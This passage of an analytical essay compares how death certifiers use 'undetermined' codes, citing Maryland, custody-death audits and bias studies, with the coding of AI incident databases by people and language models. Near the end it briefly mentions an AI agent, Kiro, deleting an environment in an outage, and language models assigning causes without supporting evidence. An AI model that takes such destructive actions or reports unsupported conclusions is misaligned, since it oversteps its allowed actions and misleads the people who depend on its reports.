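The corrections are also harder to apply to AI incidents. Nearly every death gets a certificate, so researchers who studied opioids knew the total number of overdose deaths and only had to estimate how many belonged in each category. Nobody knows the total number of AI incidents. Ruhm could also learn from certificates that named a drug, because it was at least plausible that the others were similar. Settled AI incidents are often those where a court or regulator forced a company to release documents, or where the company willingly explained because a user had made the mistake, so they are a poor guide to the cases that stayed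 open.

The Lancet study could measure what official records had missed because the same deaths had also been counted independently. Most AI incidents have no second count. Car crashes are one of the few exceptions, since companies report them to the American regulator and newspapers also cover many of them. Researchers could match the two sets and check how often a crash coded as driver error in one is recorded in the other as having the driving system engaged.

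## What happens when "undetermined" is used too freely

Even when coders can record doubt, the totals are unreliable if some coders do so far more readily than others. In some American states, for example, death certifiers leave almost no overdose deaths undetermined, while for years Maryland's medical examiners classified most of theirs as undetermined.

### Maryland's overdoses and its neighbours'

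*Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States* (Rockett, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) covers the 111,583 drug deaths from 2008 to 2010 that certifiers recorded as suicide, accident or undetermined. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 people for five states and the whole country. Its last column gives the share of overdose certificates that named at least one drug, a rough measure of how well a state tests for drugs.

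| State | Suicide | Accident | Undetermined | All three | Undetermined share | Named a drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 82% | 98.6% |
| Utah | 2.5 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 16.9 | 39% | 94.2% |
| Arkansas | 1.9 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 24% | 76.7% |
| Virginia | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 8.2 | 4% | 92.7% |
| South Carolina | 1.7 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 1% | 59.8% |
| United States | 1.7 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 12.2 | 8% | 75.1% |

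Maryland's overall rate of drug deaths was almost the same as the national one, but its recorded rate of accidental overdose was the lowest of any state, about an eighth of the national figure. An official who ranked states by accidental overdoses would have given Maryland the lowest priority for help. The state also distorted the national count, because it had just under 2% of the country's people but, at these rates, nearly a fifth of its undetermined drug deaths.

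Poor testing does not explain Maryland's high undetermined share, since its certifiers named a drug on nearly every certificate. The type of office does not explain it either. Maryland and Virginia border each other, both have a single statewide medical examiner system, and both named drugs on more than nine in ten certificates, but the undetermined share was 82% in Maryland and 4% in Virginia.

Rockett and colleagues did find a link between toxicology and a related measure, the share of drug deaths that certifiers call suicide. If a state names drugs on 55% of its certificates instead of 50%, the odds of a suicide finding are about 6% higher. Region mattered more, with odds 43% higher in the West than in the South after allowing for drug naming and office type. The researchers had expected states with county coroners to find fewer suicides than states with centralised medical examiners,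 but the data did not support this. With only 50 states to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it could not examine differences between offices within a state.

That leaves local custom, which is harder to measure. Hanzlick and colleagues acknowledge that certifiers often explain how they classify a death by saying "that's the way I was trained". Some American coroners in the 1970s would not record a suicide without a note, according to *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note*. In *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, its report on 2022, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that poisoning accounted for more than half of the undetermined deaths. The report attributes the variation between certifiers partly to differences in definitions, training and "philosophies".

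Maryland seems to have used an unusually strict standard of proof. Discussing an overdose in a hotel, a spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that there must be "clear, undisputed evidence for anything else" before the office will use a code other than "undetermined." That is much stricter than the test in the guide by Hanzlick and colleagues, who note that certifiers have traditionally classed acute drug deaths as accidents when nothing suggests intent. If "undisputed" means about 95% certain, the formula set out earlier implies that a wrong code is 20 times as harmful as an "undetermined" one. That is hard to defend for an ordinary fentanyl overdose. The spokesperson's remark is recent, however, so it may not describe the rule the office followed in 2008.

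### What undetermined overdoses have in common

A high undetermined rate could also mean that certifiers have less evidence in those cases. Rockett, Caine and colleagues (2018), in *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths*, compared 36,190 suicides with 4,391 undetermined deaths in 17 states from 2011 to 2013. Among the drug deaths, 42.2% of the suicides had left a note, compared with 1.3% of the undetermined cases. A note raised the odds of a suicide finding about 45-fold for overdoses and about eightfold for shootings and hangings. Certifiers rarely need a note to recognise a hanging as a suicide, but in an overdose it may be the only evidence of intent.

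More autopsies would not settle many of these cases. Pathologists had autopsied 83% of the people whose deaths stayed undetermined, compared with 51% of the suicides. Hanzlick and colleagues call manner of death "circumstance-dependent, not autopsy-dependent".

Maryland's data weaken this comparison. Maryland was one of the 17 states, and at its 2008–2010 rate it would have supplied more than a third of the undetermined deaths, so the typical undetermined case in the study partly reflects Maryland's cases. The raw percentages, unlike the researchers' statistical model, don't account for differences between states.

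In 2020, Maryland's medical examiners used "undetermined" far more for some kinds of death than for others. They certified 782 firearm deaths and left one undetermined, but they left about two-thirds of drug deaths undetermined.

### A falling share that looks like a surge in accidents

Maryland's medical examiners have since changed how they code these deaths. The table comes from the Maryland Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *2020*, *2022*, *2023* and *2024 Annual Reports*. It covers deaths from drugs, alcohol and other chemicals among the bodies the office examined, so its figures are not exactly comparable with the 82% above.

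| Year | Accident | Suicide | Undetermined | Undetermined share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 860 | 61 | 1,825 | 66% |
| 2022 | 1,144 | 74 | 1,278 | 51% |
| 2023 | 1,342 | 66 | 970 | 41% |
| 2024 | 980 | 55 | 627 | 38% |

Between 2020 and 2023, deaths recorded as accidents in this group rose by 56%, while deaths under the three codes together fell by 13%. A health department that tracked only accidents would have concluded that the epidemic was worsening, when fewer people were dying. Suicides hardly changed, which suggests that certifiers were mostly using "accident" for deaths they would once have recorded as undetermined.

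The annual reports contain only tables and charts and don't explain the change. The decline took several years, whereas a new rule with a start date would normally cause a single drop, so individual certifiers may have changed their habits at different times. Hanzlick and colleagues accept that a certifier may adopt a new approach without amending old certificates, but they advise first telling the officials who keep the state's death records, a warning that readers of the annual reports also need.

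The reports also give different figures for the same year. The 2023 edition gives 2,231 undetermined deaths from all causes for 2023, and the 2024 edition gives 1,150. The figure for 2022 dropped from 2,356 to 1,425. The total number of deaths did not change, and most of the cases no longer coded as undetermined are now counted as natural deaths. The lower totals are close to the number of undetermined deaths among the bodies the office had examined, 1,106 in 2023 and 1,429 in 2022.

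The office had most likely been entering "undetermined" for deaths that were reported to it but that it never examined. If so, it had investigated only about half of the deaths in the original 2023 figure without reaching a conclusion, and had not looked into the rest. Separate codes for "not reported" and "pending" exist to prevent this. An outsider who used the first total to measure how often investigations fail would have overestimated by a factor of about two.

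### Which rate would be right

The state with the lowest rate of "undetermined" rulings does not necessarily classify deaths best. In 2022 the New Hampshire Office of Chief Medical Examiner reviewed 486 overdose deaths and recorded 459 as accidents, 23 as suicides and four as undetermined, less than 1%. That pattern is in line with advice from ASTHO, the association of state health officials, that "accident" is best for most drug deaths and "undetermined" is appropriate when the autopsy suggests suicide but the investigation does not, or the reverse.

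Rockett and colleagues suspect that such low undetermined rates hide suicides. Among Americans aged 15 and over, the undetermined share of drug deaths fell from 14% in 2000 to 6% in 2015, and the suicide share fell from 19% to 10%, while the accident share rose from 67% to 84%. They argue that overworked certifiers enter "accident" when they have little information, so more suicides were recorded as accidents as the number of deaths grew. But the opioid epidemic probably also caused a real increase in accidental deaths, and the shares alone don't show how much of the change came from each.

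For *Accidents and undetermined deaths*, eight experts reread samples of 600 deaths from 2008 in each of Norway, Sweden and Denmark, using the same documents as the national registers. They confirmed 69% of the recorded accidents in Sweden and Norway and 78% in Denmark. They moved most of the others, between 19% and 26% of the recorded accidents, to "undetermined" and few to suicide. By these experts' standards, the registers were using "undetermined" too rarely.

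Nobody knows the true rate for any of these places, so a high share alone doesn't prove that certifiers overuse the code. Maryland's share is suspicious because it was many times higher than in a neighbouring state with the same kind of office and similar testing, and because it then fell by more than 40% in four years with no sign that the evidence had improved.

### Infant deaths and a rule that leaves them all open

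Sometimes the rule requires an undetermined rate of 100%. Maryland's medical examiners recorded 54 sudden unexplained infant deaths in 2023 and 41 in 2024, and they coded the manner of death as undetermined in every case. This follows the advice of Hanzlick and colleagues on infant deaths that remain unexplained after a full investigation. Because certifiers published that advice, anyone can interpret the 100% rate.

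The causes that certifiers record for these deaths are harder to track. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) fell from 1.1 to 0.6 deaths per 1,000 live births in the United States between 1993 and 2001. Much of that fall was surely real, because a public campaign raised the share of parents who put babies to sleep on their backs from 17% to 72%. *Death Certification and Surveillance* reports that since 1999, use of the SIDS code has kept falling while use of the codes for accidental suffocation in bed and for unknown causes has risen, and that the decline in sudden unexplained infant deaths as a whole has slowed or stopped. So part of the later fall in SIDS came from certifiers recording the same kind of death under other codes.

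Death certifiers had good reasons to move away from the term SIDS. Investigations improved, and more certifiers came to doubt that unexplained infant deaths share one natural cause. By 2014, only about half of American medical examiners and coroners would still use the term for an infant death that a thorough investigation had failed to explain.

The statistical code for an infant death depends on the certifier's wording. If a certifier writes "sudden unexplained infant death", coders will often file it under SIDS. If a certifier with identical findings writes "undetermined", coders file the death under ill-defined causes, and it no longer counts as an unexplained infant death in the ranking of leading causes. In a 2018 survey of accredited offices, about equal numbers used each wording. Researchers now often add the SIDS, unknown-cause and suffocation codes together, because the total stays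 steady when certifiers change their wording. However, this total mixes explained deaths with unexplained ones.

### Deaths in police custody

Overusing "undetermined" does more damage when someone benefits from leaving the question open. David Fowler, Maryland's chief medical examiner from 2003 to 2019, testified in 2021 for the defence of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer convicted of murdering George Floyd. Fowler said he would have classified Floyd's death as undetermined, and attributed it to heart problems, with drug use and possibly car exhaust as contributing factors. More than 400 medical professionals criticised the testimony, as The Baltimore Banner reported, and Maryland's Attorney General ordered an audit of deaths in custody during Fowler's tenure.

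The audit team began with more than 1,300 deaths and selected the 87 in which someone died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint, according to Forensic Magazine's *Audit*. Three independent forensic pathologists reviewed each one. In results released in May 2025, the reviewers disagreed with the office's manner of death in 44 of the 87. The Seattle Medium reported that the office had certified 12 of the deaths as homicides and that the reviewers counted 48. In the other 36, all three reviewers chose homicide and the office had chosen undetermined, accident or natural. In five more cases, two of the three chose homicide.

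*Forensic failures*, a Baltimore Banner article reposted by the police union lodge FOP Lodge 4, reports that most of the flagged deaths had "undetermined" on the certificate. It adds that Fowler favoured this ruling when he thought there was too little information for a firm conclusion.

A death under restraint nearly always has another possible explanation, such as heart disease or cocaine use. A certifier who needs undisputed evidence can therefore rule every such death undetermined, even though "homicide" on a death certificate does not imply a crime. In *Audit Identifies Significant Misclassifications of Deaths*, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General reported patterns consistent with racial disparities and the use of "excited delirium", a diagnosis that medical bodies have discredited.

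Fowler did not immediately reply to The Baltimore Banner's request for comment. The state's association of prosecutors said it could neither support nor oppose the findings until it finished its own investigation. The medical examiner's office has not changed the certificate in any of the 41 cases, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *OCME Audit Case Review in 2010 Death of Mary Croker*. The Attorney General's staff have been checking whether any case deserves a new criminal investigation. In September 2026 they found too little information to reopen the case of James Adell, who died in 2013 after an officer restrained him. That does not contradict the pathologists, since a prosecution requires much stronger evidence than a death certificate does.

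The audit's reviewers, working in the 2020s, may have taken restraint more seriously as a cause of death than most pathologists did in 2005, and unanimity among three of them doesn't rule that out. The team also looked only at deaths after restraint, so the 44 disagreements don't show how the office coded the other 1,200 deaths in custody. Still, the office called 12 of the restraint deaths homicides and the reviewers called at least 48 homicides, a gap too large for a few hard cases to explain.

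### Warning signs in an AI incident database

The first sign of overuse is the one Maryland showed, an ordinary total with an unusually large share of cases left undetermined. Suppose two groups of volunteers code outages that involve AI tools. Both see about the same number of incidents a month, but one leaves contribution undetermined in 60% of them and the other in 10%. The outages are unlikely to differ that much, so the editors should compare the rules each group follows. The same comparison will matter between countries if regulators start to share incident reports. A language model that codes a whole database is like one very large office, so a single sentence in its instructions, such as "choose undetermined unless the evidence is clear", could have the same effect as Maryland's standard.

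A high rate of "undetermined" for one developer needs more care to interpret, because developers have different kinds of incidents. Suppose coders leave contribution undetermined in 40% of software outages and in 10% of court filings with invented citations. A company with 30 outages and 10 filings should then have about 13 undetermined incidents (30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1). If it has 14, its 35% share may look bad next to a database average of 20%, but the mix of incidents explains nearly all of it. If it has 24, the mix doesn't explain the excess, and someone should reread those records.

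Small samples will produce false alarms. If coders mark 15% of all incidents "undetermined", a developer with only five incidents has about a one in six chance of having two or more undetermined ones by luck alone. Among 60 such developers, about ten would look suspicious.

When a developer's rate of "undetermined" codings is too high even after this adjustment, the editors should ask who holds the missing evidence, because withheld logs can raise the rate even when the coder is careful. One way to check is to separate the incidents where only the company had the logs from those where a customer, hospital or court had them too. If the undetermined cases cluster in the first group, the problem is disclosure, and better coding will not solve it.

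In the third pattern, a coder's rate is far from that of colleagues who handle similar incidents, or it changes suddenly. A sudden change may have an innocent cause, such as a batch of incidents from an unusually secretive industry. It can also mean that the coder is tired, has begun to read fewer sources, or has reinterpreted the rule. Maryland's restated totals suggest also checking whether coders are entering "undetermined" for incidents that nobody has yet examined.

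Editors should pay particular attention to undetermined codes that benefit a party to the incident. Hardly anyone gained from an undetermined code in the overdose cases, but the police did in the custody cases, and the developer or deployer may in an AI incident.

### Keeping the code for cases that need it

The easiest safeguard against overusing "undetermined" is a written reason that describes the evidence. In *How did Billy die?*, Castaneda tells of a 29-year-old man whose body was found face down in a Baltimore County stream in March 2021. He had taken several drugs, and the autopsy also found scrapes and signs of drowning and hypothermia. A pathologist who reviewed the file for The Baltimore Sun said that he could have been in a fight, fallen from a steep culvert or been pushed, and that the autopsy could not show which. The witnesses contradicted each other, and there was no camera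 footage. A reader who knows these details can see why the case is open and what would close it, but could not learn either from "no undisputed evidence", which would fit almost any death.

The reason also matters to the people involved. The man's mother told Castaneda that an overdose finding would at least have given her an answer. Maryland's office left 14,813 deaths undetermined from 2015 to 2023, and some of the families may have had no answer only because of the standard the office applied.

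When coding an AI incident as "undetermined", the coder could choose a reason from a short list and add a sentence of detail. The list might include logs the company has not released, logs nobody kept, conflicting accounts, and doubt about what would have happened without the system. Editors could then tally the reasons. If a coder's usual reason is that the company denies responsibility, that coder has misunderstood when to use "undetermined".

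A second reader should look at an undetermined record before publication, at least when the code favours a party to the incident or the harm is serious. This reader should check whether the stated reason prevents any answer, even a broader one, and whether anyone tried to get the missing document, which is a narrower task than coding the incident again. If possible, the reader should come from outside the group that coded the incident. Baltimore Beat reported that the Maryland audit team recommended external peer review, better documentation and standard procedures for restraint deaths. Small databases could arrange outside review by checking each other's records.

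Editors should also publish their undetermined rates for each field, type of incident and coding group, with the rule in force and the date it took effect. *Injury Mortality Surveillance* (2025), a guide from the US association of state epidemiologists (CSTE), tells analysts to run a similar check by calculating the share of injury deaths with unspecified codes before they compare states. It warns of the same distortion that made the opioid counts too low.

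If editors treat a high published rate of "undetermined" as a failing, coders will lower it by guessing, which produces the same errors as forcing a choice. Maryland's undetermined share fell from 66% to 38%, but the annual reports don't show whether the added accident codes are correct. Editors should treat the rate as a reason to reread the records, never as a target.

Of these safeguards, only rereading a sample can show whether the codes are right, and what it can find depends on how the sample is chosen. Maryland's auditors selected deaths that involved restraint, whatever the code on the certificate, so they found homicides that had been recorded as accidental or natural deaths as well as undetermined ones. They would have missed the accidental and natural ones if they had reread only the undetermined certificates. The Scandinavian experts, who also reread settled cases, found the opposite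 fault, that a cause had been assigned too quickly. The maintainers of an AI database will miss that fault if they reread only its undetermined records.

Even a small sample can be useful. If auditors reread 50 undetermined records and would settle ten of them, the true share of undetermined records that should be settled is probably between about 11% and 33%. That range is too wide for ranking coders, but it is enough to show the editors whether they have a problem. They should repeat the audit because coders' habits change. The audit team in Maryland recommended another independent audit after five years, according to The Baltimore Banner. A database whose coding rules or language model change every few months would need one much sooner.

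## Checking whether people and language models code alike

When a second reader recodes a sample, the editors need a measure of how well the two sets of codes match. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of records to which both readers gave the same code. It can be high by luck, because two people who both enter the commonest code most of the time will often match without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

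kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance between two coders is the sum, across all codes, of the share of records one coder gave that code multiplied by the share the other gave it.

### Adding "undetermined" to a two-way choice

Suppose two coders decide whether an AI system contributed to each of 100 incidents. In 60 the evidence is clear, and both enter "contributed" for 35 and "did not contribute" for 25. In the other 40 nobody could tell. If the form forces a choice, the coders guess, and their guesses match half the time. Each coder enters "contributed" 55 times and "did not contribute" 45 times, so the chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505.

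Now the editors add "undetermined" as an option. In the middle column below, the first coder enters it for all 40 unclear incidents, while the second enters it for 15 and guesses the other 25 (13 "contributed", 12 "did not"). In the last column, both coders follow the same written threshold. Each enters "undetermined" for 35 of the 40 incidents, including 30 in common, and guesses the other five (three "contributed", two "did not").

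| | Forced choice | "Undetermined" allowed, different thresholds | "Undetermined" allowed, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "contributed" | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Both "did not contribute" | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Both "undetermined" | – | 15 | 30 |
| Different codes | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 32% | 34% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

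With different thresholds, percentage agreement falls but kappa rises, because coders are less likely to match by chance when there are three codes. An editor who looked only at the percentage might drop the new code, while one who looked only at kappa would keep it without noticing that one coder uses it more than twice as often as the other. The difference is visible in the share of incidents marked "undetermined" by at least one coder that both coders marked that way. This share is 38% (15 of 40) in the middle column and 75% (30 of 40) in the last.

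Kappa can also mislead when nearly every record has the same code, as will happen when coders record whether AI was involved in each incident in an AI incident database. If two coders each answer "yes" for 95 of 100 incidents and their five exceptions don't overlap, they agree on 90. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance alone, so kappa is about −0.05. The editors should look at the ten disputed records before they conclude that the coders are unreliable.

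### Certifiers and the same 23 deaths

In 1995 the National Association of Medical Examiners sent short descriptions of 23 deaths to its more than 700 physician members and asked them to classify the manner of each death. Researchers analysed 198 replies. According to *Mind your manners. Part III* (Hanzlick and Goodin, 1997), more than 90% of the respondents chose the same manner in only four scenarios, and more than 70% did in only 12. In two scenarios no answer had a majority.

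Even if 70% of certifiers call a death a homicide and the other 30% call it an accident, two certifiers picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

*Mind your manners. Part II* (Goodin and Hanzlick, 1997) reports that certifiers with a board certificate in forensic pathology classified deaths no differently from those without one, and that past threats of lawsuits had no effect. Classifications did differ somewhat by state. Few respondents had received formal training in death certification, and they did not widely recognise any book or person as an authority. These findings fit the later gap between Maryland and Virginia, where similar offices with similar testing left very different shares of overdoses undetermined.

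The researchers also gave a cause-of-death statement for each scenario to a government nosologist, who assigned a statistical code from the international classification. The manner implied by that code matched the certifiers' most common answer in 18 of the 23 scenarios. Hanzlick and Goodin found this encouraging, and it suggests that one trained coder with fixed rules can come close to the majority view. But where certifiers were almost evenly split, matching the slightly larger group is poor evidence that the code was right.

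Comments on the association's 2002 guide, which are separate from the 1995 replies, show which kinds of death certifiers disagree about. Hanzlick and colleagues recommended "suicide" for a death in Russian roulette, but one reviewer thought some of these deaths were accidents. They recommended "accident" for a fatal allergic reaction to food, but two reviewers preferred "natural". They also recommended "accident" for an infant left in a hot car, where the competing choice was "homicide". For a firefighter's heart attack at an arson scene, they recommended "natural", but one reviewer preferred "homicide".

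In all four, the certifiers can know everything that happened and still disagree about the rule, and an "undetermined" ruling doesn't settle that disagreement. One reviewer wanted a separate category, "unclassified", and another already used it for cases such as a mentally ill man who jumps off a building because he thinks he can fly. Hanzlick and colleagues told certifiers to treat "unclassified" and "undetermined" as synonyms for the time being, which groups deaths whose facts are known with deaths whose facts are missing.

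Editors of an AI incident database should sort their coders' disagreements by cause before counting them. If one coder blames a chatbot for an invented citation and another blames the lawyer who didn't check it, no log will resolve the disagreement, and the editors need to write a rule for assigning blame. If the coders disagree about whether the chatbot displayed a warning, a document is missing and "undetermined" may be correct.

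### Details that change the verdict

Coders can also disagree because of something that has little to do with the evidence. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) gave 133 pathologists the same medical findings about a child aged three and a half who died soon after reaching hospital. A caretaker had found the child unresponsive on the living-room floor, and the examination revealed a skull fracture and bleeding around the brain. The researchers told 65 of the pathologists, chosen at random, that the child was Black and the caretaker was the mother's boyfriend, and told the other 68 that the child was white and the caretaker was the grandmother.

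| Manner of death | Black child, mother's boyfriend | White child, grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | 38 (58%) | 40 (59%) |
| Homicide | 23 (35%) | 9 (13%) |
| Accident | 4 (6%) | 19 (28%) |

Of the 133 people, 78 (59%) answered "undetermined", in almost equal shares in the two groups. An editor who compared only the rates of "undetermined", as the previous section recommended, would have seen nothing wrong. The added details affected the answers of the 55 people who gave a definite answer. A database that recorded the most common answer would enter "undetermined" for both versions. If it discarded the undetermined replies first, it would enter "homicide" for one child and "accident" for the other.

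The study was controversial. Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out 'Emotional' Response to Controversial Study* reports 22 letters about it in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, including the authors' replies. In one letter, Gill, Pinneri and colleagues (2021), officers of the medical examiners' association, objected that the survey had gone to anatomic pathologists and not specifically to forensic ones. Dror and his co-authors replied that they were studying manner-of-death decisions, whoever makes them. The objection doesn't explain why two randomly chosen halves of the same group answered so differently. The low response rate (133 of 713) is a better reason not to treat 59% as the rate among certifiers in general.

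Peterson and colleagues made the more serious objection that the caretaker's identity was relevant, citing research showing that stepparents and unrelated carers abuse children far more often than grandmothers do. Dror and colleagues replied that it is a fallacy to infer what happened to one child from what is true of a group. The critics have a point, since a background rate is weak evidence about a single case. But background rates come from certifiers' verdicts, so a habit of suspecting boyfriends could inflate the next estimate, much as Australian coroners' expectations helped raise the recorded rate of Indigenous suicide.

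The critics also complained that race and caretaker changed together, so the study couldn't show which one mattered. The original article had conceded this. *Authors' Response to Peterson et al Commentary* (Dror, Melinek and colleagues, 2021) added that the study's question had been about irrelevant information in general, not race. Several critics demanded a retraction. The journal's editor asked three outside bodies to investigate, and none found grounds for one.

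*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) then tested details that certifiers do need. The study showed 252 people autopsy photographs from four gunshot deaths, along with a history and scene photographs that pointed to either suicide or homicide. Most of the participants who gave a job title were medical examiners or forensic pathologists. The final answers included 153 suicides and 25 homicides when the context pointed to suicide, and 10 suicides and 181 homicides when it pointed to homicide.

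Much of that shift is proper, because the history is evidence. The answers participants gave before they had it are more worrying. Two of the four groups saw the photographs first and had to answer then, with "undetermined" as an option. Only 82 of their 269 answers (30%) were "undetermined". In one group, 20 of the 33 people who answered the fourth case called it a homicide from the wound alone. After they read a history that suggested suicide, two still did, and 19 called it a suicide. Some participants may have treated the first answer as provisional, and many skipped cases, so the 30% is rough. But it suggests that people will often assign a code on too little evidence even when the form lets them decline.

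### The MIT pilot

Language models could have the same weaknesses, and one model may code a whole database. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to apply several taxonomies to the AI Incident Database. Simon Mylius described the tool for the database in 2025, and his spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

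MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded ten incidents under five taxonomies, using only the incident reports and the same instructions as the eight models being tested. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a code for each rating, which served as the answer key for the models.

Two of the taxonomies are ordered scales, with harm severity running from low to high and EU AI Act risk level from minimal to unacceptable. For these, MIT measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a large gap between two ratings much more than a small one. Before their discussion, the two reviewers scored 0.31 on harm severity ("fair" on a common scale) and 0.56 on EU AI Act risk level ("moderate"). So two informed people with the same articles and instructions often rated the severity of an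 incident differently.

Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other on severity, broad type of risk and cause. The models did poorly on risk level under the EU AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. MIT then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. But MIT had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result shows that clearer wording can fix known errors, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on new incidents. MIT plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents to check this.

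The comparison also favoured the models. If two reviewers agree on 60 of 100 ratings, and the consensus matches each of them on half of the other 40, each reviewer matches the consensus on 80 ratings. A model that matches it on 65 would beat the "human baseline" of 60 but do worse than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model's score with that of a third reviewer who took no part in the consensus.

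Ten incidents are also too few for fine comparisons, as MIT acknowledges. A model that codes eight of ten correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

MIT also measured self-consistency, or how often a model gave the same rating when it coded the same incident three times. Opus 4.6 averaged 94% across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, averaged 69%. A database needs a consistent coder, or a routine rerun would change its totals. But a consistent code can still be unsound, as the ONS accident rule showed.

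The most important limitation for unsettled cases is that the models had to pick one category in each taxonomy and could not answer that the reports didn't support any rating. MIT is considering letting future models score the relevance of every category. That would help with an incident that belongs to two risk domains, but relevance scores still don't show whether the evidence is good enough to choose a category.

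Agreement with a consensus also doesn't show that the evidence supported the code. For example, if most articles about the Cost Explorer outage open with Kiro's decision to delete the environment, two reviewers and eight models could all code the outage as an unintentional failure by an AI. Percentage agreement would be 100%, but Amazon's unpublished report could still show that the misconfigured role was to blame.

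### Letting a model decline to answer

Models vary greatly in how often they decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or didn't attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had one of the lowest rates, 4%.

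Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on this test and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

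These figures cover factual questions, not incident coding. A model coding an incident can read the articles, so it may guess less, or it may repeat a journalist's guess. A database has to run its own test and should score it to suit its own threshold. Artificial Analysis subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and leaves the score unchanged for no answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, a database that has a 70% threshold and gives one point for each right code should subtract 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 points, for each wrong one.

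The first change is to add "undetermined" to the list of answers for every question, next to "not reported", and to state the threshold for using it. The MIT tool already does part of this. According to the AI Incident Database, the tool assesses whether the reports contain enough information and gives each incident a confidence rating. But one rating per incident can't show that the developer's identity is certain and the cause is not.

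Next, the model should copy out the passage that supports each code, or the conflicting passages if the code is "undetermined". A short program can check that the copied words appear in the source. A second reader, who may be another model, then codes the incident again using only the question and the copied passages. If this reader enters "undetermined", the first code needs review. These checks catch invented quotations and codes that the passages don't support, but a genuine quotation can still repeat a false claim.

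Repeated runs help if something changes between them. The editors can run the model ten times, shuffling the order of the options and the articles each time, and send any incident whose code changes to a human coder. They should not treat nine matching runs out of ten as 90% confidence.

The editors can also copy the design of the child-death study and change a detail that should not matter. For example, the model could code the same outage once with Amazon as the deployer and once with a small start-up. If "undetermined" appears mainly in Amazon's version, the model is favouring a famous company. Dror, in *Cognitive bias*, a presentation to a committee on deaths in custody, similarly asked whether certifiers might call a death outside custody a homicide but leave an identical death in custody undetermined. The critics' complaint that the study changed race and caretaker together applies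 here too, so the editors should change one detail at a time.

In the most direct test, editors choose incidents that a court ruling or regulator's report has settled, and make a second copy of each record without the passages that settled it. The right code for the second copy is "undetermined". The test must also include the full copies, or a model that always answered "undetermined" would get a perfect score. Here are invented results for two models on 50 such pairs.

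| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full records: right code | 47 | 40 |
| Full records: wrong code | 2 | 1 |
| Full records: "undetermined" | 1 | 9 |
| Stripped records: "undetermined" | 15 | 42 |
| Stripped records: any other code | 35 | 8 |

An ordinary agreement test would use only the full records, and Model A would score higher, 94% to 80%. But on the stripped records, Model A assigns a cause 70% of the time without evidence for it. Model A enters more correct codes if fewer than about 21% of real incidents lack a deciding fact, and Model B does if the share is higher. If a needless "undetermined" counts only 0.3 as much as an error as a wrong or unsupported code does, that threshold drops to about 5%. For questions such as technical cause, where public evidence is often thin, most databases would be better off with Model B.

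The 35 unsupported codes are also worth reading. If 30 of them are "misuse", the editors have learned that the model defaults to that code, which they could not have seen in the finished database.

The deciding fact may survive in a stripped record's headline or in a later article's summary, so someone who has not seen the full version should confirm that the stripped one leaves the question open. A model may also remember a well-known incident from its training data and supply the missing fact. Recent or obscure incidents are safer, as are records with changed names. Technical outages are another good source. In ITBench-AA, a test run by Artificial Analysis, an AI agent identifies the component responsible for a failure from saved alerts, events and traces. Deleting the data that point to the component would make each task test whether the agent can decline to name one.

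Human coders should take the same test. If they also assign a cause to most of the stripped records, as most participants did with the gunshot photographs, their consensus is a poor standard for scoring any model.

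## Publishing totals that include undetermined cases

Suppose a database holds 200 incidents from one year. Using a published threshold, its coders recorded 90 as misuse, 50 as system failure and 60 as undetermined. If a journalist asks what share of the incidents were misuse, the editors could answer 45%, 57%, 64% or 75%, depending on how they count the 60 undetermined incidents.

All four answers come from one sum. Assume that each undetermined incident was really either misuse or a system failure, and let q be the share of them that were misuse. Then:

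misuse share = (90 + 60q) ÷ 200

Nobody knows q. Anyone who publishes a single figure has picked a value for it, often without noticing.

### Leaving the undetermined cases out

The quickest method is to drop the 60 unsettled incidents and divide 90 by 140, which gives 64%. The editors don't have to guess about any incident, but a reader who applies the 64% to all 200 assumes that q is also 64%, meaning that the unsettled incidents have the same mix of causes as the settled ones. That is reasonable if the gaps are unrelated to the cause, as when a volunteer ran out of time, but it is a poor assumption if companies release fewer logs when their own system failed.

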